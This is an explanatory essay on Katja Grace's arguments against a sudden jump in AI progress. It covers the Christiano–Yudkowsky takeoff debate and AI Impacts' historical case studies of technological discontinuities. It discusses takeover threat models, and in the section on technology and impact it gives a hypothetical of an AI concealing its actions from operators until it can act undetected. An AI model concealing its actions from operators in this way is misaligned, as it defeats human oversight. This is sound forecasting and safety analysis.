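# Katja Grace's "Will AI see sudden progress?" and the case against a discontinuity in AI

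## What Grace asked, how she measured a jump, and where she came down

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Some people who study its risks expect AI to improve step by step, so that the last system before AGI is only a little worse than AGI. Others expect a single advance to take AI from modest abilities to overwhelming ones, with little or no warning. In February 2018, Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of advanced AI, collected eleven arguments for a sudden jump. She found none compelling and called the question open.

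Her work appeared as two texts that readers often confuse. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a web page of 23 February, contains the main content. It sets out each argument, the replies to it, and what further evidence would strengthen it. A day later, Grace (2018) linked to that page in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, a note of a few paragraphs that makes almost no arguments of its own, and asked readers to send in whatever she had missed. She complained that the debate had been "disappointing in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind", and that much of the evidence was in private conversations. She supposed that she was "probably missing things", since many people who had thought about the subject gave a sudden local takeoff substantial probability.

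The debate she meant goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published the exchange as a book, and describes its main question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, a scenario nicknamed "foom". Hanson agreed that machines would eventually beat people at nearly every mental task. But he later explained on the blog Overcoming Bias that he found it hard to accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources takes its machine within weeks from weaker than a single person with ordinary tools to stronger than everyone else.

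Much safety planning depends on whether AI progress will jump. If it does, one party might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, or the fate of the world might depend on a single deployment of a single system. AI Impacts judged that both outcomes arguably require a large jump, so the case for preparing for them depends on the case for a jump. Gradual change would leave more time for correction. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how people could use that time to test AIs slightly below the human level, watch how they respond, and bring governments along. However, Grace wrote in her post that someone could take over the world even without a step change in anything, though she thought it less likely.

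### Years of progress in one step

Grace uses "discontinuity" to mean a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what its past trend predicted. She measured the size of a discontinuity by how many years progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain. In her example, the best rating on a ratings list for chess programs rose in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of earlier progress.

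If a measure had been improving by a fixed amount each year, the size of a jump in years is the gain divided by that amount. If it had been improving by a fixed percentage $g$ each year, an advance that multiplies it by $k$ is worth $\ln k / \ln(1+g)$ years. A tenfold advance counts as a jump of about 116 years in a field that had been improving by 2 percent a year, but only a little more than three years in a field that had been doubling every year. The size of a discontinuity in years therefore measures how surprising an advance is relative to the past trend, rather than how large or dangerous it is.

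How to extend the past trend and what counts as a single advance remain matters of judgment. Speaking to Filan (2021) in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace conceded that the idea of a single advance was vague. She said that if many small improvements arrived within ten minutes, she would be open to checking the measure every ten minutes instead.

A discontinuity is different from fast growth and from AGI arriving soon, though the three are easily confused. An ability that has doubled every month for years and doubles again this month is growing extremely fast, but it is exactly on trend. AGI could be three years away on a smooth curve, or fifty years away with a sudden jump before it. The term "slow takeoff" adds to the confusion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who published his own treatment of the question on the same day as Grace's post, expects a slow takeoff. *Arguments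 about fast takeoff* (Christiano, 2018) defines this as the economy doubling over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, which is slow only compared with a fast takeoff.

Grace also distinguished between progress before AI can do much to help build better AI and progress after that point. Her work on discontinuities mainly concerns the earlier period. She told Filan that a strong intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would be strange enough that the record of other technologies could not rule it out. But for such an explosion to start from nothing, AI's usefulness to AI research would first have to jump from poor to good, and the record of other technologies is evidence about whether such a jump is likely.

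Her unit breaks down when a measure starts at zero. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one on the first day of production. The earlier rate of progress was zero, so that step equals infinitely many years of progress at that rate, and the same is true of every new product. AI Impacts set these cases aside for separate treatment because they are common and mostly uninteresting. It also set aside measures that include irrelevant detail (Xootr miles per dollar will jump more than transport miles per dollar) and measures that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might shoot up if one rich person took an interest. This leaves natural measures of things people want. That seems the right filter for the purpose, though the choice of which measures count as natural partly determines how rare jumps turn out to be.

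### A low base rate, then a search for exceptions

Grace argued in two steps. She first asked how likely a particular large jump would be if one knew only that AGI is a technology, and judged it quite unlikely. By early 2018 AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years' progress on natural measures and knew of several other likely ones. The documented cases involved nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. Grace thought that only nuclear weapons were arguably very important.

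Five cases don't give a rate without the number of technologies searched, which the page doesn't include. A larger investigation followed, and by 2021 it had found ten jumps of more than a century in 38 trends, though Grace told Filan that one can't easily recover a frequency from that kind of search. But she also told him that while a technology may well jump somewhere in its history, it is much less likely to jump at one particular level of progress. For AI the level that matters is the approach to AGI, and a jump at some other stage would not have the same consequences.

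Given the base rate, anyone who thinks AGI is special has to show why. Six of the eleven arguments are attempts to do this, using claims about intelligence or about AI's own record, such as the short evolutionary distance between apes and humans or the success of the game-playing program AlphaZero. The other five would apply to almost any new technology.

### Five arguments that fit almost any technology

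Grace thought the argument from what AI Impacts calls deployment scaling rests on a confusion. The argument is that software is cheap to copy, so once a developer has built one AGI it can run a great many, and the amount of intelligence outside human brains might leap almost overnight. Grace replied that nearly every product, and software above all, costs far more to develop than to reproduce, yet new software does not usually cause jumps. A better audio player, for example, can spread to many machines, but people switch gradually because they already have one that is only slightly worse. She granted that human-level software, if it appeared in the world of 2018, would spread fast and bring a discontinuity. But the jump would come from the software's sudden existence, and copying would only amplify it.

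A variant of this argument starts from hardware. Developers of AGI use computing power to search for a workable design, train a system of that design, and run it, and each step probably takes much less computation than the one before. So when the search succeeds, there should be enough hardware to train many systems and run vast numbers of them. Grace again answered that this hardware would otherwise have been running somewhat worse software, so high-level capability jumps only if the new design is far better than the last. She was less sure here, and thought it more plausible that she had failed to understand a stronger version that others find compelling.

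Both replies rely on the assumption that a predecessor nearly as good is already in wide use, which is the continuity in dispute. They show that easy copying and spare hardware give no independent reason to expect a jump, but they don't show whether that predecessor will exist.

Even if measures that begin at zero are excluded, a new kind of thing can start high on some other measure. Grace called this argument "starting high". The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also raised the maximum joy caused by a roller coaster. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and nobody had built an albatross-sized one before it. AGI might likewise start high, but on a measure that matters. It would be an especially novel kind of thing, and it may not come in versions that are poor but functional. A mature version would be far more capable than anything that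 exists now, so even a minimal one might be powerful.

AI Impacts answered that an important new trait would show up in some older and broader measure. If AGI suddenly had an ability that could revolutionise the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would also jump, and people had been measuring and improving that long before. A start from zero is therefore interesting only when it also produces a jump in an existing measure, which is rare. Grace knew of no tendency for technologies that become valuable to begin with larger jumps, although she had not searched for one specifically. She added that if an ideal AGI would be much smarter than a human, humans show that lesser general intelligences can function.

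Self-driving cars illustrate the argument from uneven skills. A car allowed to drive itself in all conditions must be at least adequate at every driving skill, and by the time its weakest skill is adequate, its strongest may be far beyond any human's. It might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, for instance, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. For the same reason, the first AI to match people at every skill could be vastly superhuman in many respects. Grace replied first that this effect should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another, which happens often, yet large jumps are rare. Her second reply was that people can usually use a machine's strengths before it replaces them entirely. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so navigation will not jump when computers start driving. She admitted that this second reply does not cover every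 skill, since a human driver cannot use the quick reactions of a computer that cannot drive safely.

The last of the five is about thresholds in the value of progress. Boats may improve smoothly, yet one day a boat can reach the next island for the first time. Similarly, a smooth rise in technical ability might bring a sudden rise in economic value, or in the ability to take over the world. Grace thought theory suggests the opposite, that value rises smoothly while technical ability may jump, and she used guns as an example. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel at just over 500 metres per second than at just under, and present guns manage 100. Manufacturers can then charge a hundred times more for the fast gun, so they have reason to keep adding effort until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When it arrives, the speed of guns may jump, but makers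 see no great jump in profit and buyers see no great jump in value for money, since the gun is both much better and much more expensive.

She called this a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supports it, beyond the case of nuclear weapons, which jumped in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. The argument also requires manufacturers who see the threshold coming and can spend more to get closer to it. It eases worries about takeover less than worries about economic shocks, because an army that paid a hundred times the price for the fast gun can still use its speed. The jump in speed may be what matters for whether one party could dominate the rest, and her argument does not rule out that jump.

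### How far the shared reply goes

All five answers rest on the observation that cheap copies, spare hardware, novelty, uneven abilities and thresholds are found throughout the history of technology. If any of them regularly caused large jumps, that history would be full of large jumps. This is a good reply to someone who claims that one of these mechanisms is enough to cause a jump. It doesn't rule out that AGI has one of them to an unusual degree, and Grace answered only that nobody had given her a strong reason to think it does.

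The greater weakness is that Grace uses the base rate twice, first to set the low starting estimate and then as the main evidence against each proposed exception. If the search for past jumps missed many of them, both the estimate and the replies would be weaker. Grace recognized this problem. AI Impacts allows that it may have "systematically failed to look properly at very broad metrics" as unusual new technologies affect them, and that it might have missed jumps from uneven skills because they look like just a first step from zero or occur in measures that are hard to track. The general arguments predict jumps in these places, so an incomplete search is a more serious problem there than elsewhere.

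Grace listed evidence that would make her think a discontinuity in AI more likely. For the argument about starting high, a counterexample would be enough, in which an important measure began high without any jump in a broader, older one. She would also count historical data showing that technologies of great eventual value tend to begin with a leap. For the argument about uneven skills, she wanted either an overlooked pattern of such jumps or a reason to expect a stronger effect for AGI, especially one that early cooperation between people and machines would not weaken. She would be hardest to persuade about payoff thresholds. Even evidence that value often jumps would strengthen that argument only mildly, because it gives no reason to single out AGI. She also said that a substantial discontinuity in recent AI, on a measure people had already been working to improve, would make her expect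 more of them.

Grace hoped to shift a stuck debate, and there is some sign that she did. When the forum LessWrong reviewed its 2018 posts, a nominator wrote that the copy of her note there, AI Impacts' *Will AI See Sudden Progress?*, "updated me quite strongly towards continuous takeoff", from a position of ignorance. The same person had already nominated Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* in the same words, so the two posts share the credit. In the vote, 59 people ranked 75 posts. Christiano's came fourth, according to the *2018 Review*, and Grace's reached neither the overall top fifteen nor the list of leading posts about AI. Its format may have hurt it, since a commenter on the *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* singled it out as a post with almost no content beyond a link and asked whether voters were supposed to count the linked page.

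Nobody seems to have written a full reply. Filan told Grace in 2021 that many people still expected fast progress, and that the obvious thing for them to do was publish a response. Grace did not know of one either. Others had told her the list of arguments was useful, and she thought some readers had changed their minds somewhat, but probably not by much overall.

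## Is intelligence different? Grace, Christiano and Yudkowsky on the arguments for a jump

Six of the arguments on Grace's list are specific to AGI. One rests on AlphaZero's record at games, and the other five concern intelligence itself: how it evolved, how it grows with brain size, whether it can improve itself, whether a single algorithm produces it, and what happens when machines begin to compete with people. Christiano discussed many of the same questions in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which, unlike Grace's list, received a detailed reply. Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in September 2021, and he and Christiano then argued about it in a chat room.

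Christiano reasons that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one. He expects the slightly worse AI to bring almost as much economic growth and military power, so the world will already be unrecognisable by the time anyone builds a very powerful AI. He therefore defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so in a slow takeoff growth would have to rise from about 3 percent a year to about 19 percent before it reached 100 percent. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this definition, at roughly 30 percent, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects at 10 to 20 percent.

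### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, yet only humans build spaceships. If a small biological change made that much difference, a small change to an AI might do the same. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, scaled this gap to the history of AI, though he called the comparison forced. Seven million years is 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4 percent of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so on this scale human-level AI would arrive with about a year's notice.

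AI Impacts lists a second version based on brain size. If humans differ from their relatives mainly in having bigger brains, extra hardware might bring disproportionate gains in AI. Brain size also correlates with intelligence among people, and fairly small differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some abilities, such as devising new theories in physics. Grace answered that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they neared AGI. A jump would require this opportunity to appear suddenly, and she knew of no reason to expect that.

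Grace answered the main argument by saying that evolution had not been selecting for the things humans are good at. It favoured short-term physical and social success, and she thought it quite unclear whether humans were better at this than earlier hominids by an unusual margin. If evolution had selected for human-like success, it could probably have produced humanlike but somewhat less capable creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains. She also suspected that much of the human advantage comes from groups, since language lets people share what they discover.

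Christiano considered this the best argument for a fast takeoff, and he answered it in much the same way. Natural selection doesn't favor traits for their benefits to distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation. Evolution could therefore have gone millions of years without making simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at science. AI developers want useful systems, so they will make such changes when they find them. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs ever better products but, unlike companies that care about profit, has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap on the day it sets one up.

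Christiano also argued that the ape example can provide only limited evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that evolution would produce such a leap merely because it was selecting for something else. Even if a leap were certain on the view that intelligence is inherently jumpy, observing one would multiply the odds of that view by at most $1/p$. If $p$ is 30 percent, someone who began with 10 percent confidence in the jumpy view should end with no more than about 27 percent. Yudkowsky answered that a theory devised to explain away the few awkward data points often doesn't deserve a high prior probability.

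Yudkowsky took the example as evidence about what designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. Natural selection produced them by adding a few genes at a time to an animal tuned for chimpanzee life. If that opened up chemistry, metallurgy and physics all at once, then a small addition to some designs can bring very broad ability, and AI developers might come across such an addition too. He granted that the curve may look different when developers aim for generality, but he objected to treating smooth progress as the default once someone has found a way to explain the main counterexample.

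Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took part in these discussions, thought Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing. The reply requires that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, which Ngo thought 50 percent likely. It also requires that developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their AIs more capable, which he thought 30 percent likely.

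His doubt about evolution came partly from research on how animals copy one another. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $q$, the skill lasts for an average of $1/(1-q)$ links in the chain of learners. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average from 10 links to 20. A steady rise in ability could then produce a sharp rise in the value of culture, even in animals that evolution was selecting for culture. The effect is probably smoother across many skills, because easy ones become teachable before hard ones.

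Ngo's doubt about developers seems more serious. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years, so they can overlook a good idea for a long time. They also choose only a measurable goal for a modern network and leave the details of its design to training. If general ability emerges as a by-product of training on something else, as Ngo thought it had with the language model GPT-3, then developers are in a position rather like evolution's. Christiano can reply that developers also test each finished model for usefulness and spend their money accordingly, whereas evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability at physics. Such testing should catch large oversights, but only in the abilities that somebody thinks to test.

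### Self-improvement and the nuclear pile

People have not been able to improve their own brains much, but an AI might be able to improve AI, and each improvement could make the next one easier. Grace pointed out that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but it could look like one from outside. She objected that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. She said she would take the argument more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect this loop to be exceptional, or a quantitative model that showed very fast growth.

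Christiano does expect runaway growth, but he argues that it will build up visibly, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. In the chat he described a point at which AI doubles the speed of the whole field, followed by another doubling perhaps six months later and another three months after that. If the doubling times start at 12 months and keep halving, they add up to 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 months. Growth would then explode within two years, but the first doubling would take a full year.

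Yudkowsky replied that even simple models of feedback don't work like this, and gave the example of a nuclear pile. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions, and the multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of new fissions that each one causes. After $n$ generations, $N_0$ fissions have become $N_0k^n$. Starting from a million, two piles that differ by only 0.2 percent in $k$ end up very far apart:

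| Generations | $k = 0.999$ | $k = 1.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 368,000 | about 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | about 45 | about 22 billion |

Yudkowsky granted that an almost critical pile preceded the first critical one, but only by an hour. Similarly, a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by a month or an hour, in which case Christiano's premise would be true but unhelpful.

The arithmetic shows that there is a threshold, but not that crossing it is fast. At $k = 1.001$ the reaction needs about 693 generations to double. A pile gets through them very quickly, but if each generation were a month-long round of AI research, doubling would take 58 years. Below the threshold, each initial fission leads to $1/(1-k)$ fissions in total, which is 10 at $k = 0.9$, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so anyone taking measurements would notice the approach. How much warning there is depends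 on how quickly $k$ rises and how long a generation lasts, and the analogy gives no estimate of either for AI.

Alexander doubted that the analogy fits. He could find nothing in AI equivalent to the neutrons a pile loses, so he thought any AI that can consistently improve itself is already "critical" in some sense. He imagined an immortal Elon Musk who could edit his own brain. Musk might eventually become superintelligent, but the first breakthrough could take years. The next could take longer, because the easiest discoveries are gone, or less time, because Musk is now a little smarter. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into ten years. If each takes 10 percent more, the tenth alone takes more than two years. So this loop also has a threshold, but progress just past it speeds up gradually.

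Yudkowsky also distrusted old growth rates because they depend on human researchers. Minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he saw no reason they should still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. This is a good argument against extending present trends past the arrival of such minds, but it doesn't establish whether minds running two or ten times as fast as ours will come first, or how long that stage would last.

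### One simple algorithm

If intelligence is conceptually simple, researchers might discover it in a few steps, or even one, and each step would be very valuable. AI Impacts gives several reasons people suspect this. Evolution found intelligence fairly quickly. Some people can imagine that the board game Go requires nearly all the mental moves needed for a wide range of intellectual work. Deep learning might even be the algorithm already, in which case we mostly lack hardware, and one would usually expect progress to be continuous.

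Grace answered that society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps are still rare. To be persuaded, she would need to learn that intelligence is unusually simple among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps, a pattern her search would have missed. Christiano also saw little sign of a "secret sauce", because past applications of AI had depended relatively little on single key insights.

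Rob Bensinger questioned this use of history in a later discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He argued that there might be a reachable algorithm, unlike current methods, that can do science as well as people can without vast computing power. Whether it exists is a fact about the physical world, and the usual size of innovations doesn't settle it. That is right, but nobody in the debate claims to know whether the algorithm exists, so the history still matters to them.

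Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, revived the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). His evidence for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is the human cortex. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million similar units, that starts out random and learns nearly everything. Its design has to fit in a small genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes believes large language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a different kind of AI to reach it, and he thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level version.

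He expects it to take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to get from the new kind of AI's first impressive result to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the same step takes millions of person-years. Unlike Yudkowsky's usual story, his does not depend on self-improvement.

Byrnes accepts Christiano's point that a worse version will come first, but argues that language models will outperform it, so hardly anyone will use it or invest in it. Language models gain ability quickly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. By the time it could do anything that language models can't, most of the work would be done. He also challenges believers in a smooth takeoff to name the bottleneck that would hold such a system back after that point, because he can't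 see one.

We have reasons to expect more warning than this. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. A short guide could explain the core of a language model, but today's models took years of work. Evolution improves things step by step, so the parts of the brain's algorithm were probably useful before the whole was complete. Developers could combine early versions of those parts with language models. The first working version would also probably run on a large cluster, well before anyone made it efficient enough for a graphics card. Byrnes doubts that adding brain-like parts to language models would achieve much, and his case depends heavily on being right about this.

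He conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but gave exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and added that a proof can be hard to find without being intricate. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. The example still shows that a valuable discovery can take a very long time, but AI's part in the proof makes it harder to assume, as Byrnes does, that language models will be only a handy tool in the search for the next kind of AI.

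Christiano's view rules out a jump from an obscure line of research. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky asked whether this view depended on AGI coming from mainstream research. Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected the research leading to AGI to have far more investment behind it than language models had in 2021, if only because speculators would see the potential. So smooth progress in language models is weak evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects the jump to come from a different line of research.

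### Competing with people

In an economy full of people, it could matter a great deal whether a machine is slightly worse or slightly better than a person, even though there may be nothing special in nature about the human level of intelligence. Grace listed this argument as the human-competition threshold. It is a special case of the argument from payoff thresholds, and it adds a reason to expect AGI in particular to cross one, because a technology seldom overtakes anything as widespread and important as people.

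She replied that people differ widely in skill, so a machine would overtake them one after another. There is usually no sharp threshold even for overtaking one person, because a job consists of many tasks and the machine will be better at some than others. She would reconsider if the range of human ability turned out to be very narrow on some dimension that matters almost everywhere.

Christiano makes a similar point about the total output of people and machines. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, while AI starts at 1 unit and doubles its output annually. Total output grows by 1 percent in the first year, 7 percent in the fourth, 24 percent in the sixth and 56 percent in the eighth. Nothing unusual happens in the year when AI overtakes people. Total output more than doubles between years three and seven, from 108 to 228, without ever doubling in a single year, so this economy meets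 Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

The sum works only if machines can produce something without people. If a person has to check every piece of work, and checking takes a fifth of the time that doing the work took, even a perfect machine can raise output per person only fivefold. Output could leap once machines become reliable enough for people to stop checking. Grace allowed for something like this when she noted that a rule forcing a choice between person and machine would create a threshold. Christiano expects people to have only a modest effect on output by the time they leave a process. Yudkowsky thought this poorly described how people dropped out of playing Go at the highest level.

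### From technology to impact

Most of these exchanges involve a disagreement about what counts as a precursor. Yudkowsky accused Christiano of assuming throughout that a system with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact. A system may contain 19 of the 20 necessary insights and still lack most of the ability, as chimpanzees do. Even when ability rises smoothly, its effects may not. An AI that can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to wait, because its operators would catch it, while one that can hide everything can act. If regulators take years to approve a vaccine, it makes little difference whether AI designs it in a day or an hour.

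Christiano said he had no strong view about shares of technology. He argued that if the final system can improve itself explosively in a day, then a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and the explosion would have started then. He added that if a world-ending system could come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky didn't expect them to, because regulation and slow adoption hold back products but wouldn't hold back an AI that has escaped human control.

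This makes world output an awkward measure. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly dies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development, objected to the measure even for people who expect gradual progress. He argued that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The abilities that bring it about may differ from those that raise output, and the two kinds can take different amounts of time to have an effect. European empires, for example, had conquered much of the world by 1700, before growth in world output clearly accelerated. New general-purpose technologies can also slow growth at first, while firms pay to reorganise around them. Kokotajlo preferred to ask whether there will be warning shots, how aware of the risk people will be, and how many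 groups will have powerful AI. Christiano still expected output to accelerate first, partly because he thought AI products would be much faster to develop and deploy than earlier products.

A measure based on ability avoids some of these delays. Tom Davidson, whose model Alexander discusses in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and less than another year to become significantly superhuman. His measure counts jobs that AI could do even if laws or cautious employers keep people in them. But it would miss a system like Byrnes's, which can do almost nothing useful until shortly before it can do everything.

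Yudkowsky mostly accepts that a weaker AI comes first, so Christiano has to show that it comes years earlier, that it can already do some of the same dangerous or valuable things, and that investors will have crowded into the line of research that leads to AGI. Yudkowsky has to explain where better technology stops bringing more ability or impact, and why companies spending billions would find no use for systems just short of the threshold. Regulation is a partial answer, but it does little to stop a company from using AI in its own research, where a system that made the work even 10 percent faster would be worth having.

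## How often past technologies jumped: the AI Impacts case studies

Grace's 2018 argument started from the claim that large jumps in technology are rare. AI Impacts had verified only about five at the time, and its researchers examined many more candidates over the next two years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a web page last substantially updated in April 2020, covers 21 areas of technology, from Egyptian pyramids to superconductors.

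### From records to years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. For those they investigated, they chose something to measure, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and looked for historical figures. At each new data point, they calculated how many years the latest gain would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed.

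In the project's example, a measure stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts this as substantial because it exceeds 10 years, but it falls just short of the 100 years required for a large discontinuity. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress in one step does not count as a discontinuity, although it would probably feel like one.

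Estimating the earlier rate of progress takes the most judgment. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential in doubtful cases. It also calls a jump robust only if it is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. This matters a great deal for old records. Columbus's second Atlantic voyage was so much faster than his first that the improvement equals 1,465 years of progress at the earlier rate, but hardly any trend existed before it, and it is not among the robust jumps.

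### What the search found

The investigation covers 38 trends, although Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number as 37 in one place and 38 in another. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial discontinuity and 15 had a large one. In all the researchers counted 88 discontinuities, which came from 63 events, because one event can move several measures. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

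| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
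| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature | 140 |

On average, a trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a decade is $1-(1-0.001)^{10}$, or about 1 percent. Yet these jumps accounted for 14 percent of progress on the average trend. Such rare jumps can account for this much progress because each one is large. For example, if a measure gains one unit a year for a thousand years and also makes a single jump of 160 units, the jump accounts for 160 of the 1,160 units gained, or 14 percent.

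A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that AI will make a large jump in the next ten years is therefore about 1 percent. But Grace asked whether AI will jump as it approaches the human level, whenever that happens. The human level is an amount of progress rather than a date, so 14 percent is the better starting point for her question. A jump somewhere in a technology's history is more likely, as Grace stressed to Filan, but the difference is fairly modest in these data, where 32 percent of trends had a large robust jump at some point.

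The yearly rate is also the less reliable figure, because nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, while some of the trends go back thousands of years and have very few early data points. A rate of 1 percent per decade may well be too low for a modern technology.

### How the jumps happened

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. The plutonium bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump to the enormous gap between the energy in nuclear reactions and the energy in chemical ones, rather than to the critical mass of material that a chain reaction needs. In AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace noted that even physicists did not generally think such weapons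 were possible a few years before the bomb, so nobody had been investing in weaker versions.

AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar from early nuclear bombs. In 2014 dollars, an additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 1946, or $111,000 if one spreads the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The evidence is weak, because the price of a bomb comes from an anecdote about an admiral and a pilot just before take-off, and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The finding fits Grace's view that value for money rises more smoothly than technical performance. Power per weight still mattered, though, because it let a single aircraft destroy a city in 1945.

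Aeroplanes were faster than ships for years before they set a record for crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to fly the 1,600 or so miles across the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes needed more range first, and they kept getting faster in the meantime. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the ocean in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and the record rose all at once to reflect 16 years of gains in aircraft speed.

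The intercontinental missile was a similar case, except that its speed and range were physically connected. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast to go far. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees needs a speed of $v=\sqrt{gR}$ to travel a distance $R$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, $v$ is about 5 kilometres per second, and the missile's horizontal speed is $v/\sqrt{2}$, or about 6,900 knots. The record for an aircraft carrying a weapon across the Atlantic was 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that could make the crossing was bound to break it by a huge margin.

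Grace pointed out that someone watching rockets could have predicted this jump. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and the speed they needed to cross an ocean was easy to calculate. The jump was a surprise only to someone who extended the record for crossings and ignored rockets. AI forecasters have plenty of trends to watch but no equivalent formula, because nobody knows what score on which test would mean an AI could run a company or a research laboratory unaided.

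Flight and missiles also weaken Grace's reply to the argument from uneven skills. She knew of no pattern of such jumps, but these are two of only ten large robust events. Her point that people can use a machine's strengths early holds up better, at least for flight, because people were already using planes for shorter journeys and knew how fast they were.

The *Great Eastern* shows how much the size of a discontinuity can depend on the curve fitted to past progress. The ship weighed about five times as much as any earlier one, and was apparently built because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. Its owners never filled the holds, and it lost money for years. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the warships' growth had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve of the form $c/(T-t)$ that reaches infinity at date $T$,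 in this case the late 1860s. No ship can be further ahead of such a curve than the time left until $T$. Measured against the hyperbola, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early, and the discontinuities in the warship trends disappear.

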